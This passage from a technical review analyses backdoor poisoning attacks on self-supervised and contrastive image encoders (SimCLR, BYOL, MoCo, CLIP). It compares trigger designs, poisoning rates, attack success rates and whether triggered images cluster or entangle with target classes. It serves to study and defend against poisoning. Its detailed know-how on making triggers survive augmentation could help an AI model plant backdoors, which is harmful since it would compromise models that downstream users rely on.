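| SimCLR | average similarity to each class | 89.14% | 2.9% |
| Autoencoder | vote of the neighbours | 22.31% | 5.3% |

If the poisoned samples had formed a single trigger cluster, they would probably have passed the vote. The nearest neighbours of each would have been the 999 others, all labelled as the target class, and another class could have outvoted them only with at least 1,000 of the remaining 1,501 neighbours. Poisoned samples scattered among clean images of the target class would also have passed. The 3.2% figure is therefore good evidence against both arrangements for this patch.

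The filter's result is weaker evidence that the poisoned samples mixed with their source classes. If the attacker drew them evenly from nine classes, there were about 111 stamped airplanes. Even if these had formed a compact group just beside the clean airplanes, the target class would still have lost the vote. The filter also doesn't record which class won.

The last row of the table shows the effect of removing labels without using contrastive training. An autoencoder also trains without labels, by compressing an image and reconstructing it. It must keep whatever helps restore the pixels, such as colours and backgrounds, and these may differ greatly between two images of the same class. When an autoencoder replaced SimCLR, the vote was wrong for more than three quarters of the clean images.

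The 5.3% is thus much less impressive than it looks. A falsely labelled image passes only if the vote falls on the target class, and an uninformative vote spread evenly over ten classes would do that 10% of the time. Leaving out the labels kept the false ones from shaping the features, but that alone didn't group images by content, whereas SimCLR did. Unlike SimCLR, an autoencoder has no second view to match, so this comparison doesn't show whether the contrastive loss or the augmentation was responsible.

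### Does cropping destroy the trigger?

Huang and colleagues claim that augmentation makes triggers unlearnable, and counting crop positions can test this claim for cropping. A 16 by 16 pixel crop can start at 17 positions along each side of a CIFAR-10 image, so there are 289 possible crops. Only one of them contains all of a 3 by 3 patch in the corner. If the patch is at the centre, 14 starting positions along each side include it, so 196 of the 289 crops contain it.

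| Side of the crop | Crops that keep a corner patch | Crops that keep a central patch |
|---|---|---|
| 12 pixels | 1 of 441 (0.2%) | 100 of 441 (23%) |
| 16 pixels | 1 of 289 (0.3%) | 196 of 289 (68%) |
| 24 pixels | 1 of 81 (1.2%) | 81 of 81 (100%) |

With 16-pixel crops, both views of an image contain the central patch 46% of the time, and exactly one contains it 44% of the time. These mixed pairs should draw stamped airplanes toward clean ones. But SimCLR varies the size of its crops from 8% to 100% of the image. A square crop with a side of 18 pixels or more, about a third of the area, always contains the central patch, and about three quarters of square crops are that large. So if cropping were what kept the encoder from learning the trigger, a central patch should be much more dangerous than one in a corner.

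Huang and colleagues tested the BadNets square at five positions. With their full defense, the ASR was 0.51% at the centre and between 0.53% and 1.41% in the corners. Without a defense, it was above 99% at all five positions. Differences of less than a percentage point are too small to rank the positions, but the centre does not show the large disadvantage that the crop calculation predicts.

The defense also worked against triggers that cropping can't remove, with an ASR of 1.73% for the blended overlay and 0.39% for WaNet's warp. But after training the encoder, it discards suspicious labels and retrains the whole network, and these later steps may account for much of the low ASR.

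Two other measurements by Huang and colleagues examine the encoder more directly. In the first, they froze the SimCLR encoder and fitted only a head to all the poisoned labels, first with ordinary cross-entropy and then with a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels. In the second, they used the tolerant loss to find the images labelled "cat" that the head fitted worst. The last column gives the share of poisoned samples among the 1,500 worst-fitted images.

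| Attack | ASR, ordinary loss | ASR, tolerant loss | Poisoned share of all images labelled "cat" | Poisoned share of the worst-fitted 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5.20% | 5.12% | about 33% | 90.87% |
| Blended | 12.19% | 6.24% | about 33% | 87.27% |
| WaNet | 9.48% | 7.08% | about 33% | 99.47% |
| Label-consistent | 5.87% | 5.43% | 25% | 34.47% |

These classifiers were right on only about 82% of clean images, so ordinary mistakes alone would send about 2% of images to any given wrong class. With the ordinary loss, the two whole-image triggers had a higher ASR than the two squares, as expected if cropping helps against squares. With the tolerant loss, most of that difference disappeared. In all three poison-label attacks, the head fit the cat label to triggered images poorly, even when every crop contained part of the trigger.

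The label-consistent attack tests this from the opposite direction, because its poisoned samples really are cats. If the encoder groups images by content, the head should fit these samples about as well as clean cats, and they were only slightly overrepresented among the worst-fitted images. The adversarial perturbation may account for the small excess. Huang and colleagues suggest that the perturbation makes these cats resemble other classes to a network, and that this is why the poisoned samples don't gather in one place.

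### What else keeps triggered images with their content

Augmentation can make a trigger useless without removing it. Cropping and resizing enlarge one part of the overlay in one view and a different part in the other. A slight warp resembles the distortion from resizing, so an encoder that has learned to ignore that distortion may ignore the warp too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, found that imperceptible triggers designed for supervised training work less well on self-supervised encoders. They attribute this to an overlap between triggered and augmented images. This explanation fits WaNet and the overlay better than it fits a bright square at the centre, which stays a bright square in most views.

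The contrastive loss itself is one reason triggered images can group by content, whatever the trigger. At 5% poisoning, a batch of 512 images contains about 26 stamped ones, or 52 stamped views. An encoder that detected only the square could narrow the candidates for a stamped view's partner from 1,023 to about 51. At best, that lowers the loss on this view from $\ln 1023 \approx 6.9$ to $\ln 51 \approx 3.9$. To lower it further, the encoder has to tell the stamped images apart, which it can do with the features it has already learned for telling clean images apart. In supervised training, the square alone is enough to predict the label and bring the loss close to zero. SimCLR also pushes stamped images away from each other, so a tight trigger cluster raises its loss.

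This push may not be essential. BYOL has no such term, yet the ASR of the BadNets attack was 0.82% when Huang and colleagues used BYOL and 0.96% when they used SimCLR. Both figures come from the full defense, so its later steps could again have hidden a difference between the encoders.

Li and colleagues put a 5 by 5 patch at random positions on images of the target class only, and the ASR reached 33.2% with SimCLR, 49.2% with BYOL and 53.1% with MoCo. This is the clearest evidence that augmentation isn't enough, since the models could still learn the patch despite cropping and colour distortion. In the poison-label attacks, by contrast, the trigger appeared on images of many classes, so without labels it was no longer associated with any one kind of content.

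## The view that self-supervised encoders learn triggers too

Even when training uses no labels, an attacker can link the trigger to the target class by adding it only to images of that class, so that the trigger and the class content appear together. The argument that self-supervised encoders learn triggers too is based mainly on such attacks.

### A patch on one class

Aniruddha Saha and colleagues tested such an attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*. They used ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes with about 1,300 training images each. They chose one target class and pasted a coloured patch of 50 by 50 pixels at random positions on half of its images, which poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5% of the data. They trained an encoder on all the images without labels, froze it, and fitted a linear head to a small set of clean labelled images, so the head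 never saw the trigger. They then pasted the patch on the 5,000 validation images and counted false positives, meaning images from other classes that the model assigned to the target class.

They repeated this for ten pairs of class and patch and for six training methods. MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF pull together views of the same image, and MSF also pulls a view towards the nearest neighbours of the other view. The other three methods train a network on other tasks instead of matching views. Jigsaw trains it to work out the order of shuffled tiles, RotNet to recognise how far an image has been turned, and MAE, a masked autoencoder, to fill in hidden parts of an image.

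| Method | Matches two views | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder | Share of the 4,950 images from other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | yes | 23 | 461 | 9.3% |
| BYOL | yes | 15 | 1,442 | 29.1% |
| MSF | yes | 13 | 830 | 16.8% |
| MAE | no | 13 | 82 | 1.7% |
| Jigsaw | no | 47 | 58 | 1.2% |
| RotNet | no | 49 | 63 | 1.3% |

A model that guessed evenly among 100 classes would produce about 50 false positives, so the attack had almost no effect on Jigsaw and RotNet. But models built on these two encoders classified only about 20% of clean images correctly, so the encoders may have been too poor to link a patch to a class. MAE is a fairer comparison because it reached about 64%. However, Saha and colleagues then trained the whole MAE network on clean labels instead of fitting only a head, and they acknowledge that this may also explain the weak attack.

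The ten pairs varied widely around these averages. BYOL's false positives ranged from 289 for vacuum cleaners to 3,682 for gas masks. With Rottweilers as the target class, MSF produced only 14, about as many as a clean encoder. Yet its accuracy on patched images was 38.8%, compared with 53.9% for the clean encoder. The poisoned encoder had evidently learned to respond to the patch, but the patch moved images somewhere other than toward the Rottweilers. Learning a trigger therefore doesn't guarantee entanglement. The head also matters, since fitting it to ten times as many clean labels raised the count from 14 to 382.

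Saha and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns the rigid patch because detecting it helps match the two views. The patch appears only with the target class, so the encoder represents it as part of that class.

They also considered a rival explanation, that the link forms when one view shows the patch and the other shows only the class. To test it, they changed MoCo v2's training so that one view of each poisoned sample came from the patched image and the other from the clean original. False positives fell from 461 to 52. This fits the argument that mixed pairs draw triggered images towards clean ones with the same content. The backdoor seems to need pairs in which both views show the patch.

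In another experiment, they pasted the patch on 5% of the training images, chosen at random from all classes, so it had no single class to become associated with. The patch then reduced accuracy by about 5 points, roughly the same drop as when they had poisoned a tenth as many images, all from one class.

The feature plots do not show whether patched images are entangled with the target class or form a separate trigger cluster just beside it. In t-SNE plots of poisoned MoCo v2 encoders, 50 patched images from ten classes lay near the clean images of the target class, whereas a clean encoder spread them out. For BYOL and MSF, Saha and colleagues describe the patched images as a cluster close to the target class. In a Rottweiler attack on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, the five most common false predictions were all dog breeds, so the patch seems to have moved images to a broad region of dogs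 rather than onto one breed.

### A trigger that survives augmentation

If both views must show the trigger, a trigger that augmentation can't remove should work better. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea into an attack called CTRL. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, fixing the patch in the lower right corner instead of placing it at random reduced the patch's ASR from 33.2% to 10.5%, which is no better than chance. The crop calculation predicts this effect of position, but Huang and colleagues did not find it with their full defense.

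CTRL's trigger is a faint colour pattern that repeats across the whole image, so every crop keeps some of it. Li and colleagues added it to 1% of the training images, all from the target class. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was 85.3% with SimCLR, 61.9% with BYOL and 74.9% with SimSiam. BYOL and SimSiam have no loss term that pushes different images apart.

They explain the attack with a simplified model in which the encoder mixes the features of an image $x$ and a trigger $r$:

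$$f(x\oplus r) = (1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha f(r).$$

Here $\oplus$ means adding the trigger, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's weight in the features. Let a plus sign mark a second view. The similarity between two views of a poisoned sample is then

$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)\cdot f(r^+) + f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\right].$$

The first term compares the content of the two views, the second compares their triggers, and the last compares content with trigger. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and all the separate feature vectors have length 1, the first two terms add up to at most 0.5. Training that brings the total close to 1 must therefore raise the last term, which makes the trigger's vector point in the same direction as the target class's. Any other image with the trigger then gains a component in that direction.

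For a triggered image $\tilde{x}\oplus r$ from another class and a clean image $x$ from the target class, their theorem gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\tilde{x}\oplus r)\cdot f(x)\right] \geq \alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest amount by which the similarity of two views falls short of 1. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the bound is 0.48 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.80 at $\alpha = 0.9$ and −0.01 at $\alpha = 0.99$. Li and colleagues conclude that too strong a trigger weakens the entanglement. But a falling lower bound only means that the theorem guarantees less. The actual similarity could remain high.

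A more serious problem is that the argument depends heavily on its mixing formula. The average of two unit vectors that point in different directions is shorter than 1, and this missing length forces trigger and content together. But contrastive methods usually rescale vectors to length 1 before comparing them. Suppose target-class content has the vector (1, 0) and the trigger has (0, 1). After rescaling, an equal mixture is about (0.71, 0.71). Two views with this vector match perfectly, even though content and trigger remain at right angles. Contrastive training therefore permits entanglement but doesn't require it, so the case for entanglement has to rest on measurements.

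In the CTRL paper, Li and colleagues added the trigger to 1,000 test images from all classes. They found each image's 100 nearest neighbours among augmented clean images and calculated the share from the target class. As the trigger became stronger, this share rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0, and the ASR followed a similar curve with a delay. This shows that triggered images of every class can move towards the target class, but not that they mix with its clean images, because the pool of possible neighbours contained no triggered images. A separate trigger cluster whose closest clean class was the target class would also have produced a share of 100%.

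### Comparing the two kinds of training directly

Much the same group, Li and colleagues, compared supervised and contrastive attacks under matched conditions in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, released in 2023 and published at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. They poisoned 1% of the training images and, in both settings, took the poisoned samples only from the target class, except in a supervised attack that computes a different trigger for each image. They trained ResNet-18 networks for 20 passes over the data with labels and 500 without, so that both kinds of network reached similar clean accuracy, mostly between 81% and 86% on CIFAR-10.

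In the t-SNE plots, triggered images were separate from the target class after supervised training and overlapped with it after contrastive training. The entanglement ratio, the share of triggered images among the nearest neighbours of clean target-class images, confirmed this in the full feature space. In the supervised attacks, the ratio was about the same as the share of neighbours from any wrong class. It was much higher in the contrastive attacks. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was about 31%, roughly equal to the share of neighbours that were clean target-class images. Neighbours drawn at random from 101 equal-sized groups would give about 1%. The pattern also held for three other network designs trained with SimCLR, and for a patch trigger.

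This is better evidence of mixing than the CTRL measurement because triggered images were among the possible neighbours. On CIFAR-10, though, the pool included 800 triggered images and the training set had only 500 poisoned samples, so at least 300 were new. If the new ones also came from the target class, their content alone could have kept them near it. The supervised encoders still separated triggered images from the class, so the two kinds of training do differ. It is less certain that a triggered image from another class, such as a truck, would mix as thoroughly with clean images of the target class.

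#### How much of the content survives

Li and colleagues then asked how much the features of a triggered image still reveal about the same image without the trigger. They estimated the mutual information between the two sets of vectors, $X$ for clean images and $X'$ for their triggered versions:

$$I(X;X') = \psi(N) + \psi(k) - \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\psi(a_i)+\psi(b_i)\right].$$

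They used $N = 2{,}000$ pairs and $k = 5$ neighbours. The function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm, and the last term is an average over all pairs. For each pair $i$, the method finds the fifth nearest neighbour, comparing clean and triggered vectors together. It then counts the vectors within the corresponding distance in each set separately, giving $a_i$ for the clean set and $b_i$ for the triggered set. If the trigger leaves the arrangement of images intact, the same images are neighbours in both sets, so the counts are small and the mutual information is high. If the trigger erases the content, neighbours in one set are unrelated in the other, and the estimate falls towards zero.

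As the trigger became stronger, the ASR of the supervised attack rose quickly and stayed near 100%, while the mutual information dropped to its minimum. In the contrastive attacks, mutual information fell gradually, and the ASR rose to a peak before collapsing. Li and colleagues conclude that a contrastive attack works best when triggered images keep some of their content. A trigger that is too weak doesn't connect the poisoned samples to each other, and one that is too strong leaves too little content to connect them to the target class.

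Part of the difference in ASR comes from the head. In supervised training, the head is trained on poisoned samples labelled as the target class, so it can assign a trigger cluster to that class wherever the cluster lies. In the contrastive experiments, the head was trained only on clean images, so the attack succeeded only if the encoder mapped triggered images to the region that the head assigns to the target class. A fair comparison of the encoders would fit both heads to clean labels. The mutual-information curves don't depend on the head, so they are better evidence that the encoders differ.

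#### A trigger cluster without labels

The patch attack shows the collapse in more detail. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 for square patches of increasing width.

| Width of the patch | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 pixels | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 pixels | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 pixels | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 pixels | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

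The individual figures are noisy, since another SimCLR experiment with a 5-pixel patch gave 33.2%, but the zeros are more informative. A single-pixel patch should have almost no effect, yet it gave an ASR of about 10%, the share of CIFAR-10 test images that belong to the target class. The ASR in these experiments therefore probably includes target-class images as successes. If so, an ASR of 0.0% means the patch made the classifier mislabel even those images.

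The patch 15 pixels wide may have gathered the triggered images in a region that the head assigned to a class other than the target, which would be a trigger cluster formed entirely without labels. Li and colleagues saw something similar when they moved a poisoned encoder to a different dataset, where most triggered images ended up in a single wrong class. The patch covers 22% of the image and could instead have hidden part of the subject, but this is less likely because hiding the subject should scatter the predictions over several classes, and some would fall on the target class by accident.

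Distances between images support this reading. For a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance within each group, measured on a common scale, was 0.56 or more for the clean classes and 0.0 for the triggered images. The zero probably marks the smallest average rather than identical features. Still, the triggered images were packed tightly enough for a density-based filter to find most of the poisoned samples.

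SimCLR's loss pushes different images apart, but at 1% poisoning it only weakly discourages such tight packing. In these experiments, a batch had 512 images and the temperature $\tau$ was 0.5, so there would be about five poisoned images per batch, or ten triggered views. If the two views of each image match perfectly and all unrelated views are at right angles, the loss for a triggered view is $\ln(e^2+1022)-2$, or about 4.94. If all ten triggered views coincide instead, the loss is $\ln(9e^2+1014)-2$, or about 4.99. An encoder that gave every view the same vector would have a loss of 6.93. A perfect trigger cluster therefore raises the loss by only 0.05, compared with a possible improvement of 2.0 over that encoder.

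The density result also changes how to interpret the entanglement ratio. If the triggered images form a small, dense group inside or beside the target class, some clean images will have mostly triggered neighbours and others will have none, but the average could still be 31%. Triggered images can therefore overlap with the target class and still group by trigger, and they seem to do both in the contrastive encoders.

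#### Do the data show two mechanisms?

Li and colleagues infer from these results that the two kinds of attack work differently. In supervised training, the network learns the trigger from the poisoned samples and ordinary content from the clean images, more or less independently. In contrastive training, the encoder learns both the trigger and the content from the poisoned samples, which it associates with the target class through their content and with each other through the trigger.

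The mutual-information results support this account, but the researchers' two other findings are weaker evidence for it. They found that the supervised loss on poisoned samples dropped close to zero within a few passes, well before the loss on clean images did, whereas the contrastive loss fell at about the same pace for both. But the contrastive task is to match two views of the same image, which an encoder has to do for poisoned and clean images alike. The contrastive losses on poisoned and clean images could therefore fall together even if the encoder stored trigger and content separately.

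Li and colleagues also cut a poisoned SimCLR encoder off at different depths and fitted a head to the output. From the shallowest version to the deepest, clean accuracy rose from 64.5% to 83.1% and ASR rose from 15.2% to 86.4%. They interpret this as the trigger and the content being intertwined, but two unrelated features that both need deep layers would produce the same pattern.

The difference in training length is another problem. A supervised network after 20 passes may not have reached the late phase in which images with the same label move towards a common mean. Granziol found, in a different network, that triggered images were much closer to the target class than the supervised plots suggest. Longer supervised training might narrow the gap that Li and colleagues attribute to the training method.

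### What later attacks confirm and revise

The claim that a contrastive attack needs triggered images to keep their content has not held up as a general rule. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, designed an attack that suppresses it. Their poisoned samples encourage the encoder to treat triggered images of arbitrary content as matches for images of the target class. To describe the intended result, they split a triggered image's vector $v$ into a part along the target direction $u$ and a remainder at right angles to it:

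$$v = (v\cdot u)\,u + v_\perp.$$

The cosine similarity between $v$ and $u$ is

$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{v\cdot u}{\sqrt{(v\cdot u)^2 + \lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}.$$

An encoder can raise this similarity by increasing the part along $u$ or by shrinking $v_\perp$, which contains whatever else distinguishes the image. If the part along $u$ is 1, shrinking $v_\perp$ from length 1 to 0.2 raises the similarity from 0.71 to 0.98. In a version of the attack that also controlled which pairs the encoder trained on, $v_\perp$ collapsed, leaving triggered images tightly grouped around the target direction. The version that only poisons the data reached an ASR between 64.8% and 97.1% on ImageNet-100, depending on the training method.

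Contrastive encoders can therefore discard a triggered image's original content, much as supervised ones do. Li and colleagues probably found that content in triggered images because of the attack they chose, in which every poisoned sample showed the target class. In both attacks, target-class content appears together with the trigger somewhere in the poisoned samples.

Two later studies also reran the older attacks and got very different results. The ranges in the table cover the training methods each group tested. The first column gives the results from the papers that introduced the attacks, with Saha and colleagues' false positives converted to percentages.

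| Attack and dataset | Original paper | Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Dai and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | not tested | 40–69% | 13–39% |
| Patch, ImageNet-100 | 9–29% | 34–70% | near chance |
| CTRL, CIFAR-10 | 62–85% | 11–22% | 10–98% |
| CTRL, ImageNet-100 | 20–39% | 0–5% | near chance |

The last column comes from *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which compared six attacks. Different poisoning rates plausibly explain some of the disagreement. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used about 2,500 poisoned samples, or 5% of the training set, while Dai and colleagues poisoned 1%. The patch attack should be stronger with more poisoned samples.

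Blurring explains part of the variation in CTRL's results. The original CTRL experiments used cropping, flipping and colour changes but no blurring. When Chen and colleagues removed blurring from their augmentation, CTRL's ASR on CIFAR-10 rose from 11–22% to 40–81%. This confirms the principle behind CTRL but limits where it applies, because a trigger that survives one set of augmentations may not survive another. Blurring may also explain why CTRL reached 97.9% with SimCLR but only about 10% with MoCo v2 in Dai and colleagues' tests, since MoCo v2 normally includes blurring.

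Chen and colleagues also trained supervised networks on the patch attack's data. The ASR was 24.8% on ImageNet-100, lower than for any of the four self-supervised methods, and 80.9% on CIFAR-10, higher than for all four. So when the trigger appears only on the target class, training without labels can make a backdoor either stronger or weaker.

However, a high ASR doesn't always show that the encoder learned the trigger. The BLTO attack computes its trigger so that a substitute encoder places triggered images close to the target class. It reached an ASR of about 99% on CIFAR-10, but Chen and colleagues found that the same triggers reached 80% to 90% on encoders that had never seen a poisoned sample, because the triggers already resembled the target class. Without testing triggers on a clean encoder, researchers can't tell whether the attack implanted a backdoor or the triggered images would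 have misled a clean encoder anyway.

The finding that triggered images pack tightly together has held up better than the individual success rates. Dai and colleagues found that triggered images had similar features whatever their original class, even under attacks with a low ASR. They propose using this density as a watermark to let dataset owners check whether someone trained an encoder on their data. Like MSF's response to the Rottweiler patch, their result indicates that an encoder can learn a trigger and group images by it without moving them to the target class.

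Other recent attacks assume that the attacker trains the encoder and the victim downloads it, so they show more about what an encoder can represent than about what it would learn from poisoned data alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained encoder can't carry a backdoor whose trigger is one of the augmentations used in training. Such an encoder gives an image and its augmented versions the same features, so adding the trigger doesn't change the features. They therefore search for faint triggers that differ from the augmentations.

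*DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that triggered images from earlier attacks tend to have one of two weaknesses. Some are hard to tell apart from augmented images, which can weaken the backdoor, and others lie visibly outside the distribution of clean images, which makes them easier to detect. The DSBA attack trains the encoder to match the overall feature distribution of triggered images to that of clean ones. Because an attacker with this much control can choose where triggered images go, the position of those images is weak evidence about self-supervised training itself. There is less evidence for attackers who can only poison the data. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) notes that most existing studies give limited insight into how poisoned samples reshape the cluster structure.

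## Whether labels or the trigger's companions decide the grouping

Most of the supervised results come from attacks that put the trigger on images of many classes, while most of the self-supervised results come from attacks that put it only on images of the target class. *DEFUSE* (2026), in its summary of attacks on unlabelled data, describes the basic method as adding poisoned images to the target class's image set. Studies of the two kinds of training therefore often differ in both the loss and the trigger's companions, meaning whatever regularly appears with it. Either difference could explain why triggered images form a trigger cluster in one case and overlap with the target class in the other.

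The table lists the cases separately. Its last two rows are for CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions.

| Training signal | Images that carry the trigger | Position of the poisoned samples | Position of triggered images from other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | many classes | trigger cluster in standard attacks | the same, since the poisoned samples come from other classes |
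| Labels | target class only | trigger cluster | no clear evidence |
| None | many classes | near their source classes | the same |
| None | target class only | near or among clean images of the target class | towards the target class in successful attacks, no plot for the label-consistent attack |
| Captions | many classes | isolated from clean images | a cluster far from their clean versions |
| Captions | target class only | isolated in one of two networks | no evidence |

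In an appendix to the CTRL paper, Li and colleagues added CTRL's faint colour pattern to 1% of the training images, spread over all classes, and trained a network with labels for 20 passes. The attack success rate was 100%, and the triggered images formed a cluster well apart from clean images of the target class. In their self-supervised attack, which used the same pattern on the target class only, the two groups were highly entangled. Both the loss and the trigger's companions differed between the two attacks, so the comparison doesn't show which one caused the difference in grouping.

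Two other experiments each hold one factor roughly constant. Li and colleagues' later comparison used poisoned samples from the target class in both settings, and its results suggest that the loss matters. Saha and colleagues tested the patch on random images, so it was not tied to any single class, and their results suggest that the trigger's companions matter too.

### One arrangement with two descriptions

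When only the target class carries the trigger, every poisoned sample's true class is the target class. If the target class is cat, a cat image with the trigger that lies among clean cat images in feature space is both "near images of its true class", as Huang and colleagues would describe it, and "entangled with the target class", as Li and colleagues would.

The position of stamped trucks in feature space can distinguish the two accounts. Stamped trucks should lie among clean trucks if the encoder groups images by content, and among clean cats, or at least closer to them, if it has learned to treat the square as part of being a cat. They could also gather with stamped airplanes and stamped ships in a trigger cluster.

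For the label-consistent attack, Huang and colleagues measured the ASR on stamped images of other classes, though they didn't plot those images. The ASR was 5.87% with a head trained by ordinary cross-entropy on the frozen SimCLR encoder. The head's training data included 1,250 stamped cats, all correctly labelled, so the head could have learned to associate any trace of the square in the features with "cat", but it did so very little. The ASR was 98.50% when Huang and colleagues replaced the SimCLR encoder with a supervised one and kept the rest of their defense.

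Under SimCLR, then, most stamped images of other classes were not grouped with the cats in feature space. Yet CTRL succeeded with SimCLR on the same dataset. Both attacks put the trigger only on images of the target class, and neither gave the encoder any labels, so something other than labels or the trigger's companions must explain the difference.

### Why the label-consistent attack fails

The number of poisoned samples is not the reason, since CTRL needed only 500 images and the label-consistent attack poisoned 1,250 cat images. The triggers differ much more, as this comparison of target-class-only attacks on SimCLR and CIFAR-10 shows.

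| Trigger | Share of the image it covers | Adversarial perturbation | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 square | 0.4% | yes | 5.9% |
| 5 × 5 patch, fixed corner | 2.4% | no | 10.5% |
| 5 × 5 patch, random position | 2.4% | no | 33.2% |
| CTRL's colour pattern | 100% | no | 85.3% |

For the last three figures, chance is about 10%, so the fixed patch did no better than the square.

Huang and colleagues instead blame the perturbation for scattering the stamped cat images. The perturbation is untargeted, so it pushes an image away from its own class but not toward any particular other class. If they are right, the square no longer has consistent companions, even though a person would see a cat in every poisoned image.

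One of their filtering results supports this. After fitting the head with the loss that tolerates wrong labels, they kept the 25,000 training images with the lowest loss, half of the dataset. These included only 13 of the 1,250 stamped cats, whereas a random half would have contained about 625. The encoder evidently didn't place many stamped cats where the head was most confident of "cat". But cats are a hard class in CIFAR-10, so a filter that compares losses across all classes would also drop many clean cats. Without a count of those, it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the perturbation.

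Other details fit the explanation less well. In the main text, Huang and colleagues say their plot shows stamped cats close to clean cats, but in the appendix they say the same plot shows the stamped cats "separated into different areas". Both descriptions can be right only if the clean cats are also spread over a broad region.

A larger perturbation should also scatter the samples more. Huang and colleagues tested perturbations that changed each pixel value by at most 16 or at most 32. When they doubled the limit, the ASR with their full defense rose from 0.01% to 0.34% at 2.5% poisoning but fell from 0.46% to 0.15% at 0.6% poisoning. These figures are so close to zero that they neither support nor contradict the explanation.

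The small size of the square offers a simpler explanation. Saha and colleagues' backdoor needed the patch in both views, but cropping often removes a four-pixel square from at least one, and blurring weakens whatever remains. Zhang and colleagues add that an encoder learns to ignore more than the exact augmentations used in training, including most slight changes that people can't see. A four-pixel square is visible on close inspection, but it might still be small enough for the encoder to ignore, in which case the attack could fail even without the perturbation.

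Adding the same square to unperturbed cat images would distinguish between the two explanations. The closest available test is a label-consistent attack that one group ran on CLIP without perturbing the images.

### CLIP as a test case

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, trains an image encoder and a text encoder on pictures from the web and their captions. Its loss is contrastive, but it matches an image with its caption instead of with another view of the same image. If $I_j$ and $T_j$ are the vectors of image $j$ and its caption, both of length 1, the image's part of the loss in a batch of $N$ pairs is

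$$\ell_j = -\log\frac{\exp(I_j\cdot T_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(I_j\cdot T_k/\tau)}.$$

A second part does the same for each caption against all the images. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the softmax assigns to caption $k$. Leaving aside the rescaling to length 1, this loss moves the image's vector in the direction

$$-\nabla_{I_j}\ell_j = \frac{1}{\tau}\left[(1-p_j)\,T_j - \sum_{k\neq j}p_k T_k\right].$$

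Training on image-caption pairs pulls and pushes image features as supervised training does, but with caption vectors in place of class weights. If an attacker gives 1,500 unrelated pictures the caption "a photo of a banana", training pulls their features in nearly the same direction, just as it does for airplanes and trucks stamped with the trigger and labeled "cat".

*CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) used this setting, poisoning 1,500 of about three million image-caption pairs (0.05%) with "banana" as the target. At this rate, a batch of 128 pairs contains 0.064 poisoned samples on average, and only about one batch in 500 contains two or more. The loss also has no term that compares two images. So, unlike SimCLR's loss at 5% poisoning, it does almost nothing to push the poisoned samples apart.

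#### A trigger cluster from a contrastive loss

To see where the trigger moved images in feature space, Bansal and colleagues added the Blended trigger to 500 clean test photographs from various ImageNet classes. They measured the distance between the clean and triggered versions as $2 - 2\cos(I, I')$, which is 0 when the two feature vectors point in the same direction and 2 when they are at right angles.

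| Image encoder | Average distance | Equivalent cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| trained on clean pairs | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| trained on poisoned pairs | 1.62 | 0.19 |
| poisoned, then fine-tuned on clean pairs with an added self-supervised loss | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| poisoned, then fine-tuned on clean images with class labels | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The poisoned encoder's features for triggered images had little similarity to its features for the clean versions. In the t-SNE plot, the triggered images formed one cluster regardless of source class. A contrastive loss therefore doesn't prevent triggered images from clustering when false captions tie the trigger to a target.

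In the last row of the table, triggered images no longer clustered after fine-tuning with ordinary cross-entropy on 50,000 correctly labelled images. Training with labels can therefore break up a trigger cluster when the labels carry no information about the trigger. False labels and false captions are a more plausible cause of the clustering than supervised training in general, although supervised training on correctly labelled but perturbed cat images also produced a cluster.

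The evidence from CLIP shows that triggered images leave their source classes and cluster together, but not whether that cluster is entangled with the clean bananas or separate from them. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random sample of 500 images contains an average of 0.5 banana photographs, too few for the plots to show where the clean bananas lie. The distance of 1.62 is compatible with both possibilities, because most of the clean images aren't bananas and should be far from the cluster in either case.

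#### Adding a self-supervised loss

Bansal and colleagues also varied the loss. The self-supervised part pulls each image towards its own augmented version, much as SimCLR does, and does the same for each caption. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each attack. The last four rows each show the model from the first row after further training on clean data.

| Training | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent |
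|---|---|---|---|---|
| caption loss, poisoned data | 99.94% | 99.45% | 99.17% | 83.58% |
| caption and self-supervised loss, poisoned data | 90.72% | 99.16% | 88.42% | 0.01% |
| then caption loss | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.12% |
| then self-supervised loss | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| then both losses | 10.46% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.08% |
| then class labels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.17% |

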